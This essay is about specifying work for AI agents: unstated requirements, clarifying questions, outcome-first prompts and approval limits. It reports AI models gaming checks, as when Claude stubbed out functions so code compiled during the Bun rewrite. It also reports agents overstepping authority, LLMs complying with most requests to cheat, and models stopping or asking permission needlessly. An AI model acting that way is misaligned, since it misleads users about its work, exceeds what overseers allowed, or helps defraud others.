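A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement can also stop doing so after an update. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. This hardly matters to someone who asks once and reads the answer, but it matters to a company whose AI travel adviser answers thousands of customers with the same prompt, because the adviser's behaviour can change even if nobody edits the prompt.

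Stating every requirement does not fully solve the problem, because models miss more requirements when a prompt contains many. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each was stated alone. When Yang and colleagues put 19 requirements in one prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and the smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some of the requirements conflicted, but the models also missed others for no obvious reason. The researchers then used a program to search for the best subset of requirements to state, which raised one model's average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

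### Whether newer models infer what is missing

Both experiments used models that are now old. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a guide for developers, says the newer model "can better infer the user's underlying goal and intended level of work".

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested that model and eleven others on this ability. In one example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the shop's request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so an agent that just follows the request will charge customers twice. If the agent reads the logs, it can work out that it must charge each order exactly once, a requirement the owner never stated.

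Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks of this kind. Each had five requirements that an agent could discover from the project's files or by running experiments. The short instruction covered at most two of them, and in 39% of tasks it covered none. OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 Sol met all five requirements in 64.1% of tasks when given a full specification, but in only 10.9% when given the short instruction. MiMo-v2.6-Pro did best with the short instruction, meeting all five in 28.1% of tasks.

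That drop makes the model look worse at inference than it is, because a single miss fails the whole task. GPT-5.6 Sol met 88.8% of individual requirements with the full specification and 48.8% with the short instruction. If success on one requirement were independent of success on the others, the chance of meeting all five would be

0.888⁵ ≈ 55% and 0.488⁵ ≈ 3%

So a model that meets about half the requirements will almost never meet them all. When the researchers told the model to treat the instruction as complete and infer nothing, it met only 31.9% of requirements, so it had been inferring some of them before.

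Some failures occur even when the agent has the information it needs. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by the twelve models. In 25, the agent substituted its own rule for one the project documented. In another 21, the agent never fixed a violation printed by a test it had run. Complaints from a simulated user helped, but after four attempts GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded on only 29.7% of tasks. Agents often fixed only the case the user reported, such as a particular double charge, without meeting the underlying rule.

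None of this contradicts OpenAI, which claims only that GPT-5.6 infers goals better than earlier models did, and Liu and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.6's predecessor. OpenAI's practical advice is more cautious than its claim. It says users can often leave out the steps but should still specify background on the subject, hard constraints, success criteria, and limits on what the model may do without approval.

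There is also a limit to what an agent can infer. Liu and colleagues studied 100 real sessions with coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions lacked requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have found 52% in the project. For the other 48%, the agent would have had to ask, or the user would have had to think of them.

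### Whether models ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice when they need to ask. They removed or obscured three to five facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks, choosing facts that an agent couldn't look up or guess. One database task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". Agents could ask a simulated colleague who knew the answers.

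When given all the facts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39.3%. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%, mostly because it asked few questions, which uncovered just 14% of the missing facts. No model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks. As in Liu and colleagues' tests, one unresolved gap was enough to fail a task, so these figures overstate how often an agent would fail on a job with a single gap.

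A round of questions at the beginning won't catch every gap, because many become visible only after work has started. Claude found 61% of the missing facts in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

Newer models do well when somebody makes them ask. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, adapted 100 software jobs from the freelancing site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agents had instructions to question a simulated client before they started building. They then worked alone, and the software had to pass every acceptance test. For two smaller models, the researchers also measured what happened with no questions at all and with the complete requirements:

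| Model | No questions | After questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for the first model and 52% for the second. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, passed 67% of the jobs after asking questions, ten percentage points more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is good evidence that models can ask useful questions, but it doesn't show that they will do so unprompted. Also, unlike most real clients, the simulated client knew the complete requirements, and a second AI system checked its answers for accuracy before the agent saw them. A client who had never considered refunds for cancelled bookings couldn't answer a question about them so easily.

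An agent can also ask too many questions. Trinh and colleagues penalized irrelevant questions because an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a method for choosing questions, finds that a model simply told to ask when necessary misses needed questions, while an older method that compares several draft programs asks many unnecessary ones. Training helps. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge when a question is worth asking. It asked questions for 85.6% of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask 84% of the time across vague and clear ones.

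OpenAI's guide advises users to tell GPT-5.6 when to ask about an important ambiguity. This is sensible, but the user has to foresee which ambiguities are important. Aporia, a tool that Kasibatla and colleagues built, does more of that work for the user by asking yes-or-no questions about the design. It keeps the answers in a list that the user can edit and writes tests for each one. When it asks Nikos whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, he remembers that he wants to hide authors' names too. In a study with 14 programmers, participants' understanding of their programs matched the code more closely with Aporia than with an ordinary planning agent.

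### When an existing program is the specification

A specification has almost no gaps when the job is to reproduce something that already exists. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of code and that the translation took 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 working at once. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model.

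An agent unsure how Bun should behave could read the old code. Bun also had about 60,000 tests, which made over a million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, not Zig, so they could test the new version as easily as the old one. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, calls this "a crucial enabling factor". He also describes how the developers of the Ladybird web browser used AI to help move its JavaScript engine to Rust. They started with parts that he notes were fairly self-contained and had extensive tests.

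Besides using the tests, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should map to patterns in Rust, and he had two other copies of Claude look for bugs in each change. Even so, Claude responded to one loose instruction, "let's get all the crates to compile" (crates are Rust's units of code), by replacing functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins that compiled but didn't do the functions' work.

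The new version passed every test on all six platforms before Sumner merged it, but it still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. One came from a block size that the old code set at 2,048. The translation used 64 as a placeholder until somebody could supply the proper value, which lowered the number of long file names that Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit, but no test did, so the tests allowed either value. A careful reader could have caught the mistake by checking the old code.

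An existing program used as a specification also includes behavior that nobody wanted. The translation copied an off-by-one error from the old code, and the smaller block size then exposed it. One test also required Bun to report an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, because the old version would otherwise have run out of memory for the task and crashed. The new version needed less memory and read the file without an error, so it failed the test.

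## How much of the method to prescribe

Sumner left the method of writing the Rust version of Bun to Claude, but he decided beforehand how patterns in the old language should map to patterns in Rust. Most requests to an AI system similarly specify both results and steps. The companies that sell the models now advise people to write fewer steps and use an *outcome-first prompt*, which gives the result, the success criteria and the limits but not the steps.

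### The case for leaving steps out

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* compares two prompts for a customer-service agent. OpenAI discourages the first, which is a list of steps. The agent inspects A, then B, compares every field, thinks through all possible exceptions, decides which tool to call, calls it, and explains the entire process to the user. The second prompt asks the agent to resolve the customer's issue end to end, and defines success:

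- The agent decides whether the customer is eligible from the available policy and account data.
- It completes any allowed action before it replies.
- Its answer contains the completed actions, a message to the customer, and anything that blocked it.
- If evidence is missing, it asks for the smallest missing piece.

Suppose a customer wants a refund for a kettle that arrived broken, where A is her account and B is the refund policy. An agent could follow every step of the first prompt, call a tool that looks up the delivery date, send her a long report of what it did, and still not refund her. The second prompt rules this out if the policy entitles her to a refund. It also covers the case where her account doesn't show when the kettle arrived, because the agent then has to ask her for the date.

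OpenAI explains that people wrote long process instructions because earlier models needed more help staying on track. It warns that with GPT-5.5, the same instructions can add noise, narrow the range of approaches the model considers, or make its answers mechanical.

The comparison favors the second prompt, though, because the first has no goal. Some of the improvement may come from adding a goal rather than from removing the steps. The second prompt also prescribes a little of the method, since it puts acting before replying. OpenAI gives no scores for either prompt.

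OpenAI does give figures on GPT-5.6's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user's request. In a sample of internal coding tests, agents with leaner system prompts scored roughly 10 to 15% higher, used 41 to 66% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) and cost 33 to 67% less. But OpenAI's advice for making a prompt leaner is to cut repeated instructions, unneeded examples and irrelevant tools, and to simplify the descriptions of the remaining tools. A developer could do all of that without deleting any prescribed steps, so the figures don't isolate the effect of outcome-first wording, though they are good evidence that clutter lowers scores and raises costs. OpenAI calls the figures directional and advises developers to remove one group of instructions at a time and rerun the same tests, which would show whether the steps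 in a particular prompt help.

Anthropic has cut even more. Shihipar reports in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One deleted passage told Claude to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. It had stopped older models from writing incorrect comments, but it was wrong for users who liked comments and for complex code that needed long ones. The new instruction tells Claude to write code that reads like the surrounding code, with a similar density of comments.

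This example shows a bad requirement rather than a prescribed method, since both the old and the new instruction describe the finished code. The new one is better because the right number of comments depends on the project. "No measurable loss" also means that the coding scores didn't rise.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* gives a more direct warning about method. *Skills* are files of instructions that a model loads for a particular kind of task, and Anthropic writes that those developed for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can degrade its output. It gives no measurements, but its *Prompting Claude Opus 5* shows one way this can happen. That guide tells developers to delete instructions such as "use a subagent to verify" (a subagent is a helper that the main agent starts). Opus 5 already checks its own work, so these instructions make it check too much, and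 removing them saves tokens with no loss in quality. For long tasks with Fable 5, however, Anthropic recommends explicit instructions to verify, so whether such an instruction helps depends on the model.

This advice still holds for newer models, but old instructions are riskier with them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than its predecessors and is more sensitive to what it reads in skills and other files. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill can make it pause and stop work early, so OpenAI strongly recommends auditing these files. An older model might have ignored an outdated step. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes a model that can run very long tasks without much guidance on method, "especially when the goal is clear".

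Anthropic's general guide, *Prompting best practices*, also covers the later Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. It recommends general instructions for guiding a model's reasoning, because Claude's reasoning is often better than what a person would have prescribed. But it recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters.

### A test of instruction files

Researchers outside these companies have tested one common kind of standing instruction, the AGENTS.md file, which developers keep alongside their code to tell coding agents about the project. It typically outlines the folders, names the tools to use, explains how to run the tests, and sets style rules. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

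Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four coding agents 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no such file, and 138 tasks from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written one. Each agent worked without a file and with an AI-generated one, and on the second set it also worked with the developers' own file. A task counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests.

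Compared with working without a file, AI-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The AI-generated files raised the cost by a statistically significant 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, and the developers' files raised it too.

The agents did follow the files' instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, and GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files, but this extra work led to little or no extra success.

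The files also contained descriptions, so this isn't a pure test of prescribing steps. Eight of the 12 developer-written files had an overview of the code, but overviews didn't help agents find the relevant files any sooner. Removing particular categories of content from the AI-generated files didn't change the results either.

There are two other reasons for caution about the result. First, the researchers had an AI model rewrite the tasks in the second set as detailed specifications, so the agents already knew what the code should do. A file might help more when the request is vague. Second, the score depended only on whether the code passed its tests. A team may have good reasons to require a certain tool or naming style, but an agent would earn no points for complying. Gloaguen and colleagues accept that the files are useful for unusual conventions, and recommend including only instructions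 that agents need and can't find elsewhere in the project.

### What a goal leaves open

In Hoare's notation {P} C {Q}, the postcondition Q doesn't restrict what happens while C runs. That matters little when a program sorts a list in memory, but a great deal when an agent can send email, delete files or spend money.

The notation extends easily to cover this. Suppose an agent's run consists of the actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. A requester can then impose several kinds of condition:

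- **Outcome:** Q holds after aₙ.
- **Forbidden actions:** no aᵢ belongs to a set F, such as bookings without a refund.
- **Order:** if aⱼ is a payment, then some earlier aᵢ is a person's approval of that payment.
- **Full script:** the run is exactly s₁, s₂, …, sₙ.

Only the full script removes all choice of method. A requester can combine the other three and still leave most of the method open, as the manager in Leeds did when she ruled out non-refundable bookings but let the clerk choose the train.

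Commercial software provides examples of goals pursued by bad means. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) mentions ride-sharing algorithms tasked with maximizing profit that urged drivers to relocate to create artificial surge pricing, and a rental pricing algorithm that engaged in unlawful price fixing. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission they did not have.

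The guides also cover milder forms of overreach. Anthropic notes that Fable 5 occasionally drafts an email nobody asked for or makes defensive backups, and advises developers to state what it should and shouldn't do. Fable 5.1 sometimes fixes nearby code or adds more tests than a change needs. Anthropic found that telling it to report such extras instead of carrying them out reduced them substantially, with no measurable change in task success.

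### Vague goals and dishonest requests

An open method can also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis and colleagues studied this with a game in which a participant saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls totaled 35 and the highest possible report was 60, so a participant could gain at most 25 cents by cheating.

In the first study, the researchers assigned 597 people at random to one of four conditions. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, and each group instructed it in a different way:

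| Condition | What the participant did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, participants in the delegation conditions could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very similar.

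Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out the lie, as she would by writing "if the roll is 2, report 6", so she can leave it to the program and avoid thinking of herself as a liar.

The 15% figure isn't strictly comparable with the other percentages, because only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. A person who set the dial at random would have had a one in seven chance (14%) of counting as honest, compared with one in three for the example sets. The 85% classed as cheating therefore include people who moved the dial a single notch. But the researchers also compared the conditions by the size of the reported rolls, and their main findings held, so the evidence that the vaguer methods led to more cheating is still good.

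The dial also set a goal without any limits. An outcome-first prompt could have required every reported number to equal the roll. That would have defined a correct report as firmly as the honest rules did and left no room for deniability. So the experiment is much weaker evidence against leaving the method open than against vague goals.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for AI models. By the participants' own classification, about 25% of these instructions asked for cheating, which is close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. The study also found no good evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

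The agents differed much more than the requests did. Across the die game and a second game about tax evasion, people fully complied with about 25 to 40% of instructions to cheat, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, complied with about 60 to 95%. All four have long since been replaced, so the rates may not apply to current models. The difference still matters for anyone who leaves the means open, because a human clerk's reluctance can set a limit that the requester never has to state.

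Köbis and colleagues then tried adding three limits: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and an explicit ban ("you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances"). They put each one either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best. In the die game, it was the only version that stopped the three models other than GPT-4 from complying most of the time. But it is also the hardest to use widely, because somebody has to foresee each kind of misconduct and write a ban for it.

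### Limits on means and authority

Since every extra rule has a downside, the guides reserve strict language for a few cases. OpenAI advises developers to use words such as "always" and "never" only for "true invariants", such as safety rules, required output fields, and actions that should never happen. For judgment calls, it recommends decision rules, such as telling a model to search again only if the first results don't answer the main question, a required fact is missing, or the user asked for an exhaustive list. An instruction to "always search twice" would make the model search again even when it already has the answer.

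The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking* describes similar advice for people who aren't developers. OpenAI recommends that they add one or two hard rules and leave the rest open. They might tell ChatGPT to keep the approved dates and budget figures unchanged, or to draft a message but not send it.

For agents that can act on their own, the next thing to settle is which actions need approval. OpenAI suggests a short policy for GPT-5.6 that ties authority to the kind of request:

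- If the user asks for an explanation, review, diagnosis or plan, the agent may inspect the relevant material and report, but it changes nothing.
- If the user asks it to change, build or fix something, it may make the local changes that the task covers and run tests that do no damage.
- It needs confirmation before it writes to outside systems, makes purchases, does anything destructive, or materially expands the task.

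OpenAI recommends stating this policy only once. Repeating phrases such as "ask first" can make the model request approval for safe actions it was supposed to take.

Agents can ask for approval too often, and GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask. In a sample prompt, OpenAI suggests making approval the last step. For example, the agent should build a whole website before asking for permission to publish it, so that the user has something concrete to approve. This is sensible for work that is easy to discard. But the prompt also lets the model act without permission on anything "strongly implied from the task instruction". An agent can misjudge what an instruction implies, so a developer who uses this wording should list the actions that always need explicit approval.

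Anthropic sets a stricter limit on money. For agents that handle payments, it recommends instructing Claude never to send a payment itself, even if somebody says they have checked and approved it. Claude prepares the request, and a person releases the money. Anthropic warns that this instruction guides the model but does not enforce the limit. If an agent must never pay, developers should give it a tool that can queue a payment and no tool that can move money.

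When a permission can express a limit exactly, it is safer than a written instruction. An agent with read-only access to the customer database can't delete a customer's record, however it interprets the prompt. But permissions can't express many requirements. An agent that is allowed to send email, for example, could still send a rude one.

### Stopping rules and reasons

An open-ended job also needs a stopping point. Someone who prescribes six steps implicitly tells the agent to stop after the sixth, but an agent that has to find good evidence could search for hours. OpenAI proposes that the agent check after each result whether it can now answer the main question with useful evidence for its factual claims. If it can, it should answer rather than search again just to improve the phrasing or add inessential details.

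Some models have the opposite fault. Fable 5.1 sometimes ends its turn by describing what it would do next, or asks permission for a step the user has already requested. Anthropic recommends telling it to check its last paragraph before it stops and, if that paragraph is a plan or a promise, to do the work right away. It should end its turn only when the task is complete or it needs something only the user can provide.

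Giving the reason for a request is another way to guide the method without dictating it. According to Anthropic, "NEVER use ellipses" is less effective than explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce them. With the explanation, a model might also avoid tables and unusual symbols, which the rule doesn't cover. Anthropic recommends telling Fable 5 what larger task the request belongs to, who it is for, and what the result will let them do.

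A reason is a poor substitute for a hard limit, however. Suppose a manager asks an agent not to email a client because the price isn't final. Once the price is final, the agent might conclude it can send the email. If she still wants to approve the email first, she should say that as well.

### When to prescribe the steps

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises against step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". Some steps are in a prompt only because an earlier model needed them, and developers can test whether a newer model performs as well without them. Other steps are there for reasons that still apply when the model improves.

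One reason to prescribe a method is that the requester needs the work done in a particular way. A bank may have to verify a caller's identity before discussing her account. If an agent discusses the account first and verifies her afterwards, it has broken the rule, even if she turns out to be the right person. A laboratory that wants to repeat an experiment needs the same procedure, because getting a similar number by a different method wouldn't be a repetition. In such cases the requester should prescribe the steps that matter and leave the others open.

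Another reason to prescribe the method is that nobody can check the result by looking at it. A parent who reads "5 ml" in an answer about a children's medicine can't tell whether the figure came from the product's label or the model's memory, and a small error could harm an infant. Anthropic therefore prescribes where Claude gets the number. For over-the-counter medicines, Claude looks up the label and confirms it against an official copy. If it can't find the label, it gives no dose from memory and refers the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Theories of managerial control similarly distinguish supervising how people work from judging what they produce.

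Prescribing steps doesn't solve this problem if nobody can tell whether the agent followed them. Anthropic's block for payments also addresses this by allowing Claude to say that a check was done only if a tool result showed it before Claude acted. Otherwise, Claude has to name the person who told it the check was done.

The third reason is that an action can't be undone. Here the important step is usually a pause for a person's decision. Let q be the chance that the agent gets an action wrong, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of having a person check first. If the check reliably catches mistakes, it is worth making when

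qL > c

Suppose an agent sends one payment in 200 to the wrong account, the average payment is £400, and the money cannot be recovered. The expected loss is £2 per payment. A one-minute check by a clerk paid £30 an hour costs 50p, so the clerk should check every payment. If the agent makes mistakes just as often in draft letters, and each takes the clerk two minutes to correct, the expected loss is half a penny per letter, so a check before every draft would cost far more than it saved.

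All three reasons can apply to one small part of a job. Suppose a company wants an agent to prepare its supplier invoices for payment. Fraudsters sometimes send forged invoices with new bank details, and Dana, the finance officer, wants to guard against this. She could write:

> Prepare the June supplier invoices for payment. By noon on Thursday, every invoice in the June folder should be either in the payment queue or on a query list with the reason. Each queued payment must match the invoice, the purchase order and our supplier record, and no invoice may be queued twice. We paid a forged invoice in March. The auditors will read the query list, so write it for people who haven't seen the invoices. You may read anything in the finance folder, but don't release payments, change supplier records or contact suppliers. If the bank details on an invoice differ from our record, first put the invoice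 on the query list. Then find the supplier's phone number in the signed contract, not in the invoice or an email, and ask me to ring it and confirm the new details. Move the invoice to the queue only after I have recorded the call and updated our record. If there is no signed contract, leave the invoice on the query list and carry on with the others. Stop when every invoice is in the queue or on the list.

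Most of this is a specification, so the agent can read the invoices in any order and compare them by writing a program or going through them one at a time. Dana prescribes steps only for changed bank details, because the auditors need a record of the call, a payment to a fraudster's account looks like any other payment in the queue, and the bank may not be able to recover the money.

The second step matters most. Without it, the agent could take the phone number from the forged invoice, and Dana would ring the fraudster, who would confirm the details. The phone call is less important. If Dana would accept confirmation through a secure website whose address is in the contract, she can rewrite the third step to allow it. She should also make sure that the agent's account can't release payments or edit supplier records, so that those two limits don't depend on the agent following her instructions.

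## Programmers' habits, and why a specification is rarely finished before the work starts

Programmers may find it harder than Dana does to leave a method open, because choosing methods is their job. Some people in the trade think this makes them worse at directing AI. A blog post by Scott Logic, a software consultancy, says that developers are "trained to think in implementations". Its example is a developer who announces "we need a Redis cache" before finding out why users are waiting. (Redis keeps copies of data in memory, where other programs can fetch them quickly.) A colleague might ask what the cache is for, but an AI agent will usually build it without asking. The post recommends asking for a result, such as an order page that refreshes in under 200 milliseconds. A cache might achieve that, but so might a faster database query, which wouldn't risk showing customers outdated prices.

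The post contains no data. Nobody seems to have compared programmers who think in steps with those who think in results, so the evidence is indirect.

*Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2025) comes closest to a test. In the study, eight professional developers and eight graduate students wrote 48 prompts for tools that generate whole programs, and rated each result from 1 to 5. Prompts with implementation guidance, such as "use a PUT route", tended to get lower ratings (r = −0.37).

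This fits the claim, but only 11 prompts contained such guidance, and it was one of 18 prompt features the researchers tested. If the prompts were independent, a correlation of this size would have a p-value of about 0.01, or about 0.17 after correcting for 18 comparisons. Participants may also have added guidance when they had a definite picture of the code, which would have made them harder to please. One of the two tools ran on GPT-3.5, which is several generations out of date.

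All but one of the same prompts stated what the program should do, and most participants never described the code or architecture they had in mind. This is evidence against the idea that programmers can't help thinking in code. Participants tended to leave out the awkward cases. Nine prompts explained how to handle errors, and three gave an example that could serve as a test.

A larger study found that training in programming helps. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 students recreate small web applications by writing prompts alone, without seeing the code. Their scores correlated with achievement in computer science at r = 0.39 and with writing skill at r = 0.29, which separately accounted for about 15% and 8% of the variation. Computer science achievement still predicted success after the researchers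 adjusted for general cognitive skills. If learning to implement made people bad at saying what they want, the better computer scientists should have done worse. But the students had sample applications to copy, so the scores reflect how well they described a result and corrected mistakes, not how well they decided what to build.

Other studies have found similar results. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a laboratory finding that people who can't program were less successful at prompting than even novice programmers. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with a programming background were modestly better at explaining a task to an AI model, although giving plenty of examples mattered more than expertise. So the claim that programmers direct AI worse than other people do looks wrong. They might still do better with fewer steps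 in their prompts, but the only evidence for this is one shaky correlation.

### Programming's own tradition of separating what from how

Programmers have also spent decades learning to separate results from methods. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas published a technique for specifying a *module*, a part of a program that other parts use. He wanted the specification to give users everything they need to use the module correctly, and its builder everything needed to build it, but nothing more to either. One of his examples was a *stack*, a pile of items from which a program can take only the newest. He described it by how its operations affect one another. For instance, adding an item and then removing one leaves the stack as it was. The description doesn't mention how the computer stores the items, so the builder can change the storage without anyone else having to rewrite their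 code.

Kowalski (1979), a logician at Imperial College London, expressed the separation in the title of his paper, "Algorithm = Logic + Control." The logic is the knowledge that a program uses to solve a problem, and the control is the strategy for using it. Better control makes a program faster without changing what the answer means. Kowalski noted that Edgar Codd had successfully argued for a similar separation in databases, with one component that defines the logic of the data and another that stores and retrieves it.

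Most databases now work this way. Suppose a shop wants to list its orders above £1,000 from customers in Leeds. In SQL, the standard language for such questions, an analyst writes:

```
SELECT orders.id
FROM orders JOIN customers ON orders.customer = customers.id
WHERE customers.city = 'Leeds' AND orders.total > 1000
```

This states which orders belong in the answer but not how to find them. If the shop has a million orders, the database could read them all, keep the large ones, and look up where each buyer lives. But if it has an index of customers by city, and there are only 200 in Leeds with ten orders each, it could start with those customers and check the totals of their 2,000 orders. That gives the same answer with about 2,200 reads instead of more than a million. The database estimates how much work each plan would take and picks one itself. So anyone who writes SQL already has some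 practice at specifying a result.

The query also doesn't specify how to sort the results. A programmer who has always seen the oldest order at the top may come to rely on that, and her report will break when the database switches to a different plan.

### What building reveals

In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982), William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued that finishing the logic before thinking about control doesn't work, although Kowalski's formula makes it tempting. They argued that the limits of the available technology can force a change in the specification, and that a choice of implementation can suggest something worth adding to it.

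Their example of a forced change is a stack. In Hoare's notation, the specification for adding an item might be

{s is a stack} push x {x is on top, and everything below it is s}

A programmer decides to store the stack in an array, a block of memory with a fixed number of places, say 1,000. There is no room for a 1,001st item, so the program can't meet the postcondition. Someone has to add the precondition that the stack holds fewer than 1,000 items, or specify what happens when it is full.

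Suppose the stack holds the changes that a text editor can undo. If the program discards the oldest item to make room, the user can undo only her last 1,000 changes. If it refuses new items, she can't undo her latest mistake, which is much worse. This decision affects everyone who uses the editor, and it arose because a programmer chose an array. A *linked list*, in which each item records where to find the next, would have had no fixed limit.

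A specifier can sometimes anticipate such a problem. Parnas's specification of a stack had a maximum depth, which he left as a number to fill in. But he knew how computers store stacks, and someone who didn't would have had no reason to think of a limit.

Swartout and Balzer's other example is a search command. Suppose its specification requires it to find exactly the text the user types. To save work, the programmer reuses an existing routine in which an asterisk stands for any run of characters. Now "col*r" finds both "color" and "colour", and the specifier may like this enough to make it a requirement. But a search for "2*3" also finds "213", which the original specification ruled out. The specifier then has to decide whether users need a way to search for an actual asterisk, which wasn't a question when every search was exact.

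Neither man opposed specifications. Both worked in Balzer's group at the University of Southern California, which was designing Gist, a specification language, and tools to turn Gist specifications into programs. *Specification and Transformation* (Feather, 1984) describes the group's work and explains why a computer couldn't do the whole conversion by itself. One reason was that discoveries made during implementation may suggest changes to the specification.

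### Dijkstra's case against natural language

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra raised a different difficulty in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a note from the late 1970s. He argued that the total amount of work isn't fixed, because people and machines also have to communicate, and a badly chosen language can increase the work on both sides. He was responding to people who hoped that instructing machines in English or Dutch would shift part of their work to the machine.

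He thought ordinary language was a bad choice because it makes nonsense hard to notice. A formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, and anyone can check whether it does. He also valued programming languages that turned silly mistakes into error messages instead of wrong answers.

A small example shows what he was worried about. A manager asks for a system in which only managers can see reports, and everyone can see the reports they wrote. This sounds reasonable. In symbols, for every user u and report r:

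sees(u, r) ⇒ manager(u)

wrote(u, r) ⇒ sees(u, r)

Together these imply wrote(u, r) ⇒ manager(u), so every author has to be a manager. As soon as a trainee writes a report, no system can obey both rules. Most people reading the English version would assume that authors are an exception to the first rule, and an AI model probably would too. They might be right, but the manager could also have meant that trainees lose access once they hand a report in, and no error message will show her that there is a choice to make.

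Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in natural language would be as hard to build as to use. They took decades to build, but students in Thorgeirsson and colleagues' study made working software with one, so he was too pessimistic about using them. Models tolerate a lot of careless wording. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite a study of novices' prompts in which the amount of information in a prompt predicted success better than its technical vocabulary did. Replacing vague terms with precise ones made little difference, but a slip that changed the meaning, such as "print" for "return", lowered the success rate.

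Formal notation can also be hard to read, a drawback he didn't mention. Feather reports that Gist specifications were so hard to understand that Swartout built a tool to paraphrase them in English. Even experienced Gist users found errors by reading the paraphrase. Formal rules expose contradictions, but they can't show that a consistent specification describes the wrong thing. An English version may make that kind of error easier to spot.

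### Finding out what is missing

When Shihipar works with Claude, he starts by assuming that his request is incomplete. In Anthropic's field guide to Claude Fable 5, he sorts what a request contains and lacks into four kinds. The table applies them to Priya's trip to London, and the last column shows which of his techniques seems to suit each kind best.

| Kind | Meaning | Priya's trip | Technique |
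|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | What the request says | She must arrive by 11:00 | Write it in the prompt |
| Known unknowns | What the requester knows she hasn't decided | Whether Priya should stay for dinner with the client | Have the model interview her |
| Unknown knowns | What is too obvious to write down, but she would recognize | No coach at three in the morning | Look at prototypes and examples |
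| Unknown unknowns | What she has never considered | The client's building requires visitors to register a day ahead | Ask the model to look for blind spots |

Before an interview, he tells Claude to start with the questions whose answers would change the program's overall structure. He can't describe the visual design he wants but knows it when he sees it, so he asks for several very different versions and reacts to them. He might also have Claude make a single web page with invented data, so he can judge the layout before it goes into the real program.

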